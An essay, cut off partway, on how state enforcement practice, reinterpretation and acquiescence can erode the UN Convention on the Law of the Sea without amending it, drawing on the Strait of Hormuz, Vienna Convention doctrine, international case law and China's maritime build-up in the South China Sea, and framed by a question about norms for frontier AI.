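# How Enforcement Practice Can Weaken a Treaty Without Amending It: Cases from the Law of the Sea and the Question for Frontier AI

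## Treaty text, treaty practice and the zones of the sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) is the main treaty on the uses of the oceans. States adopted it in 1982, it entered into force in 1994, and the United Nations treaty record now lists 172 parties. Its 320 articles divide the sea into zones and settle who may fish, drill, sail and arrest ships in each. The parties have never formally amended it, but states have changed how it works in practice. A state can build up the laws, agencies and ships it uses to enforce its own view of its rights, make physical changes that are hard for others to reverse, or argue that the text allowed its conduct all along. States have long used these methods in disputes at sea. This raises the question of whether practice could also weaken the norms that governments and companies have begun to agree on for frontier AI, the most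 capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is a current example of practice departing from a treaty's text. The United Nations' *Part III Straits Used for International Navigation*, the part of UNCLOS on such waterways, gives all ships and aircraft a right of transit passage, meaning continuous and expeditious transit that nobody may impede. The states along a strait may make some rules for passing ships, but those rules must not have "the practical effect of denying, hampering or impairing" the right, and no state may suspend it. This wording has not changed since 1982. IANS's *Iran introduces permit, registration rules for ships transiting Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Iran began to require ships to register in advance, obtain a permit and insurance, and file their requests 48 hours before arrival. By 30 November,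 according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*, a tracking service counted 5.4 commercial transits a day, compared with 84.8 before the crisis.

Those figures partly reflect the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026. Mines and projectiles keep ships away regardless of their paperwork. The figures also include only ships whose transponders broadcast a position. The US military says that its escorted lanes are open and that more than 4,000 commercial vessels have crossed under its protection in recent months, so the tracker probably misses many ships. Still, a ship's captain cannot count on being able to use the right of passage, although it is the same on paper as in 1982.

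### Three layers and four outcomes

The text of a treaty is its wording. Its legal meaning is what that wording requires when correctly interpreted. States may dispute that meaning for years, and a court may never settle it. The treaty's practical effect is what it makes states and private actors do. UNCLOS itself treats practical effect as distinct from wording, and not only for straits. Article 24 forbids coastal states to impose requirements that have the practical effect of denying or impairing passage through their territorial sea (United Nations, 1982). A requirement that looks harmless as drafted can therefore be unlawful because of its effect on shipping.

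If a coastal state starts to demand permits in a strait where the treaty forbids them, the demand is a breach, however many ships comply. If the parties come to agree that the treaty's wording already allows a requirement of advance notice as a traffic-safety rule, they have reinterpreted the treaty. Modification by practice would go further, because the parties' agreed conduct would replace the obligation with one that the wording cannot support, such as passage by permission only. Lawyers dispute whether conduct alone can do this. Disuse, or desuetude, ends a rule altogether when the parties have long stopped applying it and accept that it no longer binds them.

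| Outcome | Text | Legal meaning | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Same | Same | Weaker for as long as the breach lasts |
| Reinterpretation | Same | Clearer or different, within what the words can bear | Follows the agreed reading |
| Modification by practice (disputed) | Same | Different, beyond what the words can bear | Follows the new obligation |
| Disuse | Same | The rule no longer binds | None |

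Erosion is a lasting loss of a rule's practical effect while its text remains unamended. A rule can erode without any change in its legal meaning. The difficult case is a breach that never ends, where a tribunal would still apply the rule but ships operate as if it no longer existed. Such a breach does not become a new interpretation merely by lasting, because the parties' later practice carries full authority only if it shows that they all agree on that interpretation.

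Some reinterpretation is ordinary and harmless. The international lawyer Alan Boyle, in *Further Development of the Law of the Sea Convention* (2005), gives the example of Articles 74 and 83, which direct neighbouring states to agree on their sea boundaries "on the basis of international law". Courts have developed that law since 1982, so the two articles now lead to different results than they did then, although their wording has not changed. Boyle adds that this works only for terms the drafters meant to evolve, and that a court that went further would be revising the treaty, which is not its job.

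### Why the parties do not amend

States can change a treaty openly by amendment, which means changing its text by the procedure that the treaty or general law lays down. The United Nations' *Part XVII Final Provisions* contains three such procedures for UNCLOS. Since November 2004, Article 312 has allowed any party to propose an amendment to the UN Secretary-General. A conference meets if at least half of the parties reply favourably within 12 months, and its members should not vote until they have exhausted every effort at consensus. Article 313 allows amendment without a conference, but a single objection within 12 months defeats the proposal. Article 314 covers amendments that concern only activities on the international seabed, which go through the Council and then the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority, the body that administers mining there.

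After an ordinary amendment is adopted, Article 316 requires two thirds of the parties or 60 of them, whichever is greater, to ratify it before it takes effect. With 172 parties, that means 115. The amendment then binds only the states that ratify it, so two versions of the treaty would be in force at once. A seabed amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the parties (129), but a year later it binds all parties.

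Boyle thought in 2005 that these obstacles would make amendment unattractive, and noted that no state had yet proposed one. Lewis (2025), in *The 'Constitution for the Oceans'*, judged a renegotiation highly unlikely and an amendment less likely still. The treaty is hard to change because states negotiated it, from 1973, as a package deal, a single text to accept or refuse as a whole, in which they traded concessions on one subject for gains on another. Maritime powers, for example, accepted wide coastal zones alongside guaranteed passage through straits. Lewis observes that what one state regards as an improvement, another will regard as undoing the package. The final provisions also protect the bargain. Article 309 rules out reservations, by which a state would exempt itself from particular rules, unless another article expressly permits them. Article 311 allows two or more parties to vary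 the rules between themselves only if they leave the basic principles and all other parties' rights intact.

Change has come instead through implementing agreements, separate treaties that develop UNCLOS or alter how it operates. Many industrialised states disliked Part XI, which covers seabed mining, and the treaty took 12 years to enter into force. A 1994 agreement removed the obstacle by "essentially rewriting" Part XI, as Lewis puts it. The agreement disapplies some provisions, revises others and prevails wherever the two texts conflict. Boyle reports that UNCLOS parties that did not join it are generally assumed to have acquiesced in the change. A 1995 agreement on fish stocks does not formally amend UNCLOS, but in Boyle's assessment it significantly changes the freedom to fish on the high seas. States adopted a third agreement, on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, in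 June 2023.

So anyone who reads only the 1982 version of Part XI will get the law of seabed mining wrong. States changed that law without amending the treaty, but they negotiated the change and wrote it down. A government that cannot win such an agreement has few formal options. It cannot make a reservation to the treaty and has little hope of amending it. Article 317 lets it withdraw on a year's notice, but it would then give up the rest of the package and remain subject to whatever rules bind it outside the treaty. Acting first and defending the action afterwards may well look easier.

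### Custom, and the states outside the treaty

The rules that survive withdrawal are mostly customary international law, which is unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Both elements are necessary. If navies salute one another out of courtesy, they create no legal duty to salute, however regularly they do it. Custom binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty on the same subject, although a state that objects openly and consistently while a rule is forming can avoid being bound by that rule.

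Treaty negotiations can start the formation of customary law. A committee of the International Law Association, a learned society, found in 1982 that the emerging consensus on a 200-mile zone at the UNCLOS conference had decisively influenced the claims states were making. The American Branch's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Exclusive Economic Zone*, written shortly afterwards, endorsed that finding. In 1985, nine years before UNCLOS entered into force, the International Court of Justice held that the zone had become part of customary law.

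This matters because the United States has never joined UNCLOS, and Iran signed but did not ratify it. The United States relies on the navigation rules as custom. In November 2026, Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, argued instead, in an interview reported in IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest*, that UNCLOS does not apply to the strait and that the laws of the two coastal states govern it. UNCLOS does not bind Iran as a treaty, but it does bind Oman, on the other shore. If transit passage has become custom, it also binds Iran, unless Iran objected persistently while the rule was forming. Even if transit passage is not custom, local law alone would not govern the strait, because the 1958 convention on the territorial sea already barred states from suspending innocent passage, an older and narrower right, through straits used for international navigation. The law of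 armed conflict complicates any verdict on wartime measures, but in peacetime Ghalibaf's conclusion does not follow whether or not transit passage is custom.

### Who holds which rights, and where

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the sea had essentially two parts. *The International Law of the Sea and the South China Sea Disputes* (Nguyen and Oude Elferink, 2025) describes a narrow territorial sea, which the major maritime powers wanted to keep at 3 nautical miles, and the high seas beyond it, which were open to all. Today about half of the ocean is under some form of coastal-state jurisdiction. States measure distances from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast, and a nautical mile is 1,852 metres.

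| Zone | Extent | Main rights | Who may enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 miles | Coastal state is sovereign; foreign ships have innocent passage | Coastal state, with limits on arrests aboard passing ships |
| Contiguous zone | Up to 24 miles | Coastal state controls customs, tax, immigration and health matters | Coastal state, for offences in its territory or territorial sea |
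| Exclusive economic zone (EEZ) | Up to 200 miles | Coastal state has rights over fish, minerals and energy; all states may sail, fly and lay cables | Coastal state for its resource laws; mostly the flag state for shipping |
| Continental shelf | Seabed to 200 miles, or farther where the continental margin does; at most 350 miles, or 100 miles past the 2,500-metre depth line | Coastal state has rights over seabed resources | Coastal state, for those resources |
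| High seas | Waters beyond every EEZ | All states may sail, fly and fish | Flag state, with exceptions such as piracy |
| International seabed ("the Area") | Seabed beyond every continental shelf | Common heritage of mankind; mining only through the International Seabed Authority | The Authority and the states that sponsor miners |
| International straits | Mostly the territorial seas of the states alongside | All ships and aircraft have transit passage | States alongside, on a short list of subjects |

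The flag state is the state in which a ship is registered. Innocent passage is passage that does not harm the peace, good order or security of the coastal state, so a ship that fishes, spies or exercises with weapons on the way loses the right. The coastal state may suspend innocent passage temporarily, in specified areas, when its security requires it. Submarines in innocent passage must surface, and aircraft have no right to it. Transit passage extends to aircraft and allows no suspension, so navies care greatly which of the two applies in a given strait.

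A coastal state is sovereign in its territorial sea, but its powers over foreign ships there are limited. It should not board a passing merchant ship to make an arrest for a crime committed during the voyage, except in cases such as drug trafficking or where the crime has consequences ashore. If a foreign warship ignores the coastal state's rules, the state may only require it to leave. States along a strait may designate sea lanes only after referring their proposals to the competent international organization, in practice the International Maritime Organization. Article 26 bars any charge for passage alone through the territorial sea but allows payment for specific services. In *Rethinking the Hormuz Toll Debate* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Soheil Golchin and Seyed Hossein Sadat Meidani find that the boundary between the two is not entirely clear.

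In the EEZ, under the United Nations' *Part V Exclusive Economic Zone*, coastal authorities may board, inspect and arrest to enforce their laws on fish and other living resources, but they have no general power to police navigation. Where the treaty does not assign a right to anyone, Article 59 provides for conflicts to be resolved on the basis of "equity" and all the relevant circumstances, a standard that a state with many patrol ships can easily argue over. The text is firmer on construction. A coastal state may build artificial islands in its EEZ and declare safety zones of normally no more than 500 metres around them, but an artificial island has no territorial sea of its own. Natural rocks that cannot sustain human habitation or economic life have a territorial sea but no EEZ or continental shelf.

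### What UNCLOS courts can and cannot do

A state that joins UNCLOS agrees in advance that another party may take it to court over the treaty's interpretation or application. Part XV of the convention offers four forums: the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the International Court of Justice and two kinds of arbitration. If the two sides have not chosen the same forum, the case goes to arbitration. The court or tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, so a government cannot end a case merely by denying jurisdiction. It can order provisional measures while the case is pending and the prompt release of a detained ship once a bond is posted, and its final decision binds both sides.

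The system is open only to parties, however, so no flag state can use it against Iran over Hormuz, or against the United States. Article 297 also exempts a coastal state's management of fish in its own EEZ and some of its decisions on marine research from binding procedures, though courts can still hear disputes about freedom of navigation. Article 298 lets a party opt out of binding procedures for disputes over sea boundaries and historic titles, military activities, and matters before the UN Security Council. ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298* records these choices, such as Cape Verde's exclusion of military activities. By one count, 43 of 170 parties had made such a declaration. Beckman (2014) explains that once a state has opted out, a dispute in the excluded category can go to binding settlement only if both sides consent.

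Governments can also opt out for law enforcement, but only in the fisheries and research matters that Article 297 already shields. A coast guard that blocks foreign ships from sailing through an EEZ can therefore still be challenged, but a navy that does the same may be exempt if its government has excluded military activities. This gives governments a reason to describe an operation as policing while it is under way and as military if it is challenged in court, although the judges decide which description fits. A ruling binds only the parties to that dispute, and UNCLOS courts have no force to carry it out. China has rejected the 2016 award that an arbitral tribunal made in a case the Philippines brought over claims in the South China Sea.

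## When conduct changes what a treaty means in law

When governments disagree about what a treaty requires, lawyers start with its text and then look at how the parties have behaved since agreeing to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for interpreting, amending and ending treaties, limits how much that behaviour can count. Its Articles 31 and 32, on interpretation, are also customary law, so they apply even to states that never ratified the convention, such as the United States.

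Article 31(1) requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 31(3), the interpreter must also take into account (a) any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application, and (b) subsequent practice in applying the treaty that "establishes the agreement of the parties" about its interpretation. Conduct that falls short of such agreement is only a supplementary aid under Article 32. An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning already reached, or to choose one where the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

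Agreed practice can give a treaty a meaning far from its ordinary wording. The International Law Commission (2022), a UN body of legal experts, gives the example of Article 5 of the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation. On an ordinary reading, the article does not require charter flights to get permission to land on the way, but states have demanded permission for so long that it is now generally accepted that the article requires it. A permission rule can therefore enter a treaty whose wording seems to exclude one, if the other parties come to accept it. A state that polices a strait or a reef on its own authority usually lacks that acceptance.

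### The 2018 conclusions

The Commission, which had drafted the articles that became the Vienna Convention, returned to later practice in 2008, and the German lawyer Georg Nolte led the work from 2012. Nolte reported in *Fifth report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) that states generally supported the work, although only 12 had by then answered the Commission's request for written comments. The 13 conclusions that the Commission adopted later that year are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). The Assembly took note of them and brought them to the attention of states, but this does not make them binding, and they carry weight only as a careful account of existing law.

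Under Conclusion 7, parties that make a later agreement or follow a practice are presumed to "intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend or to modify it". The conclusion leaves the amendment rules in the Vienna Convention and customary law unchanged, and adds that changing a treaty through practice "has not been generally recognized". That wording does not rule out such a change, and in its commentary the International Law Commission accepts that some case law supports modification by practice in theory, unless the treaty indicates otherwise.

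Because of the presumption, courts are reluctant to find that a treaty has changed. They tend instead to broaden what counts as interpretation, sometimes beyond the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms. A government that wants a rule to change therefore does better to present its conduct as a reading of the existing text than to admit that it wants a new rule.

Conclusion 10 provides that the number of parties that must actively take part in a practice "may vary". It also requires a common understanding that "the parties are aware of and accept". Every party must therefore accept the understanding, and an active minority cannot bind the rest without their acceptance. The Commission had explained in 1966 that it left out the word "all" before "parties" only to avoid suggesting that every party had to act. The agreement can be informal and need not be legally binding.

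One dissenter can be enough to prevent conduct from changing what a treaty means in law. In a dispute over Germany's external debts, a tribunal refused to infer a tacit understanding from letters between the agencies that administered the debt, because the Bank of England had taken a different view. Similarly, when the European Communities pointed to the practice of 76 World Trade Organization (WTO) members, a WTO panel reasoned that even if all 76 had adopted it, this would show only that many members had chosen a different approach from that of the United States. The European Court of Human Rights has been less strict. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* it found "practically universal agreement" on a point although two states were possible exceptions.

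A state determined to change what a treaty means has most to gain from other parties' silence. Under Conclusion 10, silence "may constitute acceptance of the subsequent practice when the circumstances call for some reaction". The silent government must know of the practice, for example because another party notified it or because it sat in a forum that discussed it. It must also have had reason to respond. International courts have been reluctant to expect governments to respond to other countries' parliamentary debates or court judgments, even when their own embassies have reported them.

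Two territorial disputes show that the other party's silence helps a state far more when it acts on a plausible reading of doubtful treaty language than when it acts against clear language. In the Beagle Channel arbitration between Argentina and Chile, Chile had exercised jurisdiction over disputed islands openly and with Argentina's knowledge, on the basis of their 1881 boundary treaty. Argentina's silence supported Chile's reading, and the tribunal added that publishing contrary maps did not free Argentina from the need to react. Around Lake Chad, by contrast, Nigeria had run schools, health services, police and courts in an area that the International Court of Justice found to lie on Cameroon's side of an agreed boundary. The court held in 2002 that Cameroon had not acquiesced in the loss of its title. Where a treaty has already fixed a boundary, the Commission infers a strong presumption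 that silence is not acceptance.

The weight of a practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it. Under Conclusion 5, the conduct of private actors is not subsequent practice, though it may help in assessing what states have done. For example, a shipping company that files a coastal state's forms does not accept that state's view of the treaty on behalf of its flag state.

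### The article that states deleted in 1968

The International Law Commission (1966) had once proposed a bolder rule, draft Article 38, which would have allowed practice in applying a treaty to modify it if the practice established the parties' agreement to the change. An earlier version also covered modification by a later treaty or by custom, but the Commission narrowed the article to practice.

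States debated the draft at the Vienna conference on 25 April 1968, and the United Nations' *38th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) records many objections. The United States feared that vice-consuls and third secretaries might misread a treaty and start a course of conduct that modified it without their governments' knowledge. The draft raised a constitutional problem for the Philippines, whose Senate had to approve any change to a treaty, and for several other states. Uruguay pointed out that a modifying practice must begin as a breach and remain one until everyone has tacitly agreed to it. Guinea thought the draft would penalise states that kept to the text. Turkey objected that if leniency could turn into a new obligation, governments would avoid it by applying treaties rigidly.

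Iraq's delegate, Mustafa Kamil Yasseen, answered that sovereign states can change their agreements in any form they like, provided that their agreement is clear, and that the act of an official who exceeds his powers would not count. Argentina asked how it could be a violation for all the parties to agree to apply a treaty differently. Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer who had guided the Commission's draft, based the article on good faith, arguing that a state that takes a position on what the law requires, and lets another state act on it, cannot later call the act illegal. Waldock also said that the Commission had nearly written "all the parties" into the text, which might have calmed some of the critics. At AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that discusses international law, India, Pakistan and the United Arab Republic had been willing to keep the article on the understanding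 that it meant all the parties.

The conference deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions, including Iran's. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and the Philippines voted for deletion. So did Chile, Peru and Costa Rica, which all later argued about practice before the International Court of Justice.

Lawyers have disagreed ever since about what the vote meant. Many writers hold that the conference simply left the question out of the convention, so agreed practice can still modify a treaty under customary law. Critics such as the American lawyer Sean Murphy reply that states conclude treaties with a solemnity that informal practice cannot match. Courts have mostly avoided the issue, and two international bodies have taken opposite positions. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights considered whether its convention still permitted the death penalty, which Article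 2 expressly allows. All but two member states had signed a protocol banning it in all circumstances, all but three of the signatories had ratified the protocol, and states were observing a moratorium. The court found this "strongly indicative" that Article 2 had been amended. The WTO's Appellate Body rejects any interpretation that would modify an obligation, and WTO rules forbid rulings that add to or diminish members' obligations.

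The International Law Commission concludes from these cases that whether practice can modify a treaty depends first on the treaty's own terms, and that no clear rule exists for treaties that are silent on the question. It also thinks that some of the objections raised in 1968 have become stronger, especially the concern that states should not use informal means to avoid the amendment procedure they agreed on. This concern weighs against modification of UNCLOS by practice, because UNCLOS has three amendment procedures and restricts side agreements between some of its parties.

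The dispute matters less than it seems for a state that enforces a contested claim, though, because both camps require the agreement of the parties. Even if the conference had kept Article 38, the article would not have helped a government whose practice other parties rejected.

### How courts have treated conduct

The boldest use of practice concerns the UN Charter. Article 27(3) requires the Security Council's non-procedural decisions to have nine affirmative votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A permanent member that abstains does not concur in the ordinary sense of the word, but by 1971 the Council had for decades adopted resolutions despite such abstentions. South Africa argued that the resolution requesting a legal opinion on its presence in Namibia was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The International Court of Justice upheld the resolution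 in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971), because the Council's members had consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no obstacle to adopting a resolution and the UN membership had generally accepted this. Some lawyers read the opinion as recognising a modification of the Charter, but the court did not say this. It is also hard to derive a rule for other treaties from the case, because it involved the founding treaty of an organisation with a public voting record.

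*Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962) is the leading case on when a state's silence counts as consent. In 1904 France, which then controlled Cambodia, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that their frontier should follow a watershed. French officers drew a map that placed the temple on the Cambodian side. Siam received the map in 1908, raised no objection and asked for more copies. In 1930 a Siamese prince visited the temple, where a French official received him with the French flag flying, and Siam again did not protest. The court held that Siam had acquiesced because the circumstances called for a reaction within a reasonable period and it gave none. It ruled that the temple belonged to Cambodia. The judges left open whether the line on the map matched the watershed. Many lawyers assume that it did not, in which case the court upheld a different frontier from the one described in the treaty because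 Siam had not objected.

Conduct counted for much less in a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River. An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany put the boundary in the river's "main channel", but the river passes the island on both sides. In *Kasikili/Sedudu Island (Judgment)* (1999), the International Court of Justice considered a British officer's report from 1912, letters between local officials from 1947 to 1951, a joint survey from 1985 and the long presence on the island of the Masubia people from the Namibian side. It found that none of this amounted to subsequent practice. The 1912 report appears never to have reached Germany. For the Masubia's presence to count, the authorities on the other bank would have had to be "fully aware of" and accept what it implied about the boundary. Failing to contest the experts' survey did not amount to agreement either,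 because the two governments had treated it as preparation for a political decision. By 11 votes to 4, the court placed the boundary in the northern channel, which gave the island to Botswana.

*Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009) concerned the meaning of "comercio" in an 1858 treaty. The treaty gives Nicaragua the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rican boats carried tourists, and Nicaragua argued that the phrase covered only goods. The judges remarked that practice can lead to "a departure from the original intent on the basis of a tacit agreement", which people who argue that practice can modify a treaty like to quote. But they decided the case on the ground that "comercio" was a general term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, so its meaning could change as commerce did, and the right covered passengers. Courts usually treat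 narrower geographical terms such as "main channel" as fixed.

In *Peru v. Chile* (2014), practice helped Chile, though less than it had hoped. Chile argued that a 1952 declaration had fixed a sea boundary running 200 miles out along a parallel of latitude. The court found no such boundary in the declaration, but it found that a 1954 agreement, which refers to the parallel as the maritime boundary, acknowledged a boundary that the two countries had already tacitly accepted. The judges decided that this boundary ran for 80 miles, based mainly on where people fished in the early 1950s. From there they drew a line at equal distance from both coasts. Peru had proposed negotiations on the boundary in 1986, which made the two states' later practice much less significant but did not affect their earlier practice.

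Practice has also settled a question under UNCLOS, which does not expressly regulate bunkering, the refuelling of ships at sea. In the *Virginia G* case (2014), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea accepted that coastal states may regulate the bunkering of foreign fishing vessels in their exclusive economic zones. It observed that several states already did so much as Guinea-Bissau did, that nobody had manifestly objected, and that ships generally complied. National enforcement did contribute to the treaty's meaning in this case, but it filled a gap in the text, several states did the same, and other governments did not manifestly object.

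### Arrangements that leave the rule alone

Even conduct that every party accepts may have no effect on what a treaty means. States often agree on a modus vivendi, a practical arrangement under which each keeps its legal position. They may also agree not to apply a treaty for a time. Under Conclusion 6, parties that have merely done either of these have taken no position on the treaty's interpretation. In the 2014 draft, which appears in the International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, the Commission said only that such parties had "not normally" taken a position. It dropped the qualification in 2018.

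In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, the two governments had issued a joint communiqué on cooperation along the river. According to Nolte's *Second report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2014), the court declined to treat it as part of the treaty basis for free navigation, because the parties were likely to revise such arrangements to suit themselves. The same reasoning would apply if a navy agreed to announce its passages through a crowded strait to avoid collisions. The announcements would show that it wanted safe traffic, but not that it read the treaty as requiring notice.

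The red crescent is the longest-running example. Article 7 of the 1864 Geneva Convention required hospitals and ambulances in war to fly a red cross on a white ground. In 1876 the Ottoman Empire announced that it would mark its own ambulances with a red crescent, because the cross offended Muslim soldiers, but would keep respecting the cross on enemy ambulances. After an exchange of letters, the other parties accepted the crescent, but only during the war with Russia that followed. The Ottomans, Persia and Siam asked for their own emblems at conferences in 1899, 1906 and 1907, and each time the other states refused to add them to the convention. In 1906, however, the other states accepted reservations by the Ottoman Empire and Persia for their emblems. The International Law Commission points out that this did not turn the earlier use of the crescent into an agreed reading of the 1864 text.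 At least until 1906, the other parties had tolerated a temporary exception, and the general obligation to use the cross had not changed.

Desuetude goes further than either arrangement, because it ends the rule. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) accepts that disuse may in fact bring a treaty to an end, but treats the legal ground as the parties' consent to abandon it, which their conduct may imply. Non-performance alone does not show that consent, even when both parties fail to perform. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had each broken a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube, and held that the treaty was still in force. Breach by one party out of 172 will therefore not end a treaty either.

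### One state's contested enforcement

Suppose a party to UNCLOS starts demanding permits from ships in an international strait and, for years, turns back those without one. To count under Article 31(3)(b), this conduct must first be an application of the treaty. A government that relies on historic rights or national law instead of UNCLOS will struggle to meet this condition, because it is not claiming to apply the convention. Iran's position in the Strait of Hormuz fails the condition because Iran is not a party to UNCLOS, and also because its chief negotiator denies that UNCLOS applies there.

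If the state does argue from the text, it still needs the other parties to accept its reading. One government that maintains the opposite reading prevents an agreement for as long as it does so, however many years the state has enforced its own reading or however many patrol ships it uses. The fact that most ships comply proves little, since their owners are private actors and may simply want to avoid detention. It is also not obvious that a landlocked state with no ships in the area has to react. Silence is much stronger evidence of acceptance when it comes from a government whose own ships the coast guard turns back. The state's demand for permits also goes beyond any possible reading of the treaty's wording on straits, so it would have to show that practice had modified the treaty, which courts avoid finding wherever they can.

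Under Article 32, a court may still consider the conduct of a single party, but it will also consider the conduct of the objecting states. The WTO's Appellate Body has described one party's practice as "of more limited value" than the practice of all, and an investment tribunal thought it would be quite novel to give substantial weight to one state's later statement. Where the treaty's wording is clear, such conduct can only confirm it.

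Contested practice may still gain legal effect later. States lack an agreement only while their positions conflict, and some may stop objecting. Long before every objector does, individual states may lose the right to complain. If a government knows of a claim that directly affects it, has every reason to respond and says nothing for decades, a court may hold that it has acquiesced, as Siam did. Because acquiescence binds only the state that acquiesced, ships from a country that gave in could in principle need permits to use a strait that stayed open to ships from a country that kept objecting, with the treaty unchanged for both.

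Conduct can also change the law by creating new custom. One state's claim cannot make general custom by itself, but it can start a trend that other states follow and come to regard as lawful, as happened with national claims to the continental shelf and the 200-mile zone. A custom can also form between just two states. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* the judges held that Costa Ricans living on the river bank had a customary right to fish there for subsistence, which the 1858 treaty did not grant. People had fished there undisturbed for a very long time, and Nicaragua had never denied that this created a right. If Nicaragua had protested, the outcome might well have been different.

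Finally, the parties may recognise an established practice in a new treaty. When governments revised the Geneva Conventions in 1929, Turkey, Persia and Egypt argued that their emblems were already a fait accompli and that nobody had objected to their use. This time the conference agreed, and Article 19 of the new convention recognised the red crescent and Persia's red lion and sun alongside the cross. More than fifty years of practice had made the crescent hard to refuse, though it had not changed the text or meaning of the 1864 convention.

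## Building the laws, agencies and ships to enforce a claim

A government that loses the legal argument about a treaty can still make foreign crews behave as if it had won. To do so, it needs an enforcement build-up, meaning it creates domestic laws, agencies, equipment and routines to enforce its own view of its rights. Much of this is lawful, but the same laws and ships can weaken the treaty if the state uses them in waters where it has no such rights or where a neighbour has a better claim.

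China is the best-documented case. *International Law as a Driver of Confrontation* (Chubb, 2026) uses the yearbooks, reports and newspapers of China's maritime agencies, along with leaked US cables, to reconstruct how the country came to police the South China Sea. China claims islands there that several neighbours also claim, and it draws a "nine-dash line" around most of the sea. Chubb concludes that UNCLOS contributed to the confrontations there because China claimed the rights in the treaty but rejected the limits that came with them.

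### From treaty rights to Chinese law

When states negotiated UNCLOS in the 1970s, China argued strongly for the 200-mile EEZ, which promised to help keep foreign militaries, above all the Soviet Union's, away from its coast. But the zone also strengthened the claims of Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei and the Philippines to large parts of the South China Sea. Ling Qing, who led the Chinese delegation, recalled realising this only in 1976, when a foreign delegate gave him a dossier of calculations. By then China could not easily change its position. It ratified the treaty in 1996, and its officials reckoned that they now had about 3 million square kilometres of water to administer, much of it disputed.

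The nine-dash line first appeared on an official map in 1947, before the treaty existed, as a claim to the islands inside the line. According to Chubb, Chinese agencies began to treat it as the limit of China's rights over the water only after 1982.

China then wrote its claims into domestic law. A 1992 law on the territorial sea, passed in preparation for UNCLOS, lets the government take "necessary measures" against passage that is not innocent. It applies around every island that China claims, including many that other states hold. In June 1996, a month after ratification, the government issued rules on foreign marine research in all "waters under China's jurisdiction". UNCLOS gives coastal states control over research in their EEZs, but China also used these rules to oppose military surveillance there, which the United States regards as a freedom of every navy. A June 1998 law established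 China's EEZ and continental shelf and reserved unspecified "historic rights" beyond the treaty. Kardon (2015), in *China's Maritime Rights and Interests*, points out that the 1998 law makes no exception for foreign warships and government ships, although these are immune from a coastal state's enforcement.

Below these statutes came many lesser rules. Kardon searched a Peking University database and found some 156 legal instruments on the EEZ alone. Chubb describes them as the output of the first two decades after ratification, but Kardon counts from the conclusion of UNCLOS, which would be 1982. The total includes departmental and local rules, and many of the instruments deal with ordinary matters such as managing fisheries, so it is a better measure of bureaucratic activity than of how far China's claims grew. Kardon explains the instruments' function by comparing the leadership in Beijing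 to a head that needs to direct its hands and feet. At least 17 administrative bodies had some responsibility for the sea, and written rules set out each one's duties.

### Agencies and ships

In the same month as the EEZ law, the State Council, China's cabinet, made the State Oceanic Administration responsible for upholding the country's "maritime rights and interests". In January 1999 the administration set up a patrol force, China Marine Surveillance, which its in-house newspaper called a "special police force" for the oceans.

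The force had few ships that could stay at sea for weeks, so in 1999 the State Council allocated 1.6 billion yuan for 13 large patrol ships and five aircraft. Chubb reports that long studies preceded the purchases and that the first ship arrived only in late 2004. The first stage provided six ships and two aircraft, and the second, which began in 2009, delivered the other seven ships by 2011. The fisheries authorities moved faster. They obtained funding for 14 ships in August 1998, two months after the EEZ law, and had begun receiving 1,000-ton vessels by 1999.

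For most of this period, the new force did little more than watch. It shadowed American surveillance ships and in 2002 began intercepting foreign military vessels, including two Russian ships that May. The first known case of the force ramming another country's ships to enforce China's claims came nine years after the EEZ law. Until then, foreign governments could read what China claimed, but their fishermen and oil companies would seldom have had to deal with Chinese patrols far from the Chinese coast.

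### Ramming and routine patrols in 2007

Many accounts in English date China's harder line at sea to Xi Jinping's rise to power in 2012. Chubb and several other researchers date it to 2007, when the new ships were available.

On 26 and 27 June 2007, armed Vietnamese vessels blocked a survey ship belonging to a Chinese state oil company. The ship had come to look for oil and gas at a site China called the 626 Work Area, about 47 nautical miles west of Triton Island, the part of the disputed Paracel Islands closest to Vietnam. China Marine Surveillance sent patrol ships to escort it, one of them from a branch more than 2,000 kilometres away. The patrol ships arrived on 29 June. The Vietnamese crews refused to leave, and the survey ship could not lower its cables. The Chinese commander then ordered his ships to ram the Vietnamese vessels, and they did so repeatedly until the Vietnamese had all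 left.

Chubb takes this account largely from Chinese state television and official yearbooks. Vietnam might tell it differently, but the Chinese sources have little reason to invent the ramming. Chen Huaibei, an official of the force, said the commanders found the order "extremely stressful" because they normally trained crews to avoid collisions. In September the authorities commended 95 staff at a ceremony in Beijing. China had explored for oil near Vietnam in 1997 and 2004 without ramming anyone. At least three of the six ships from the first stage of the building programme took part in the 2007 operation, which would hardly have been possible without them.

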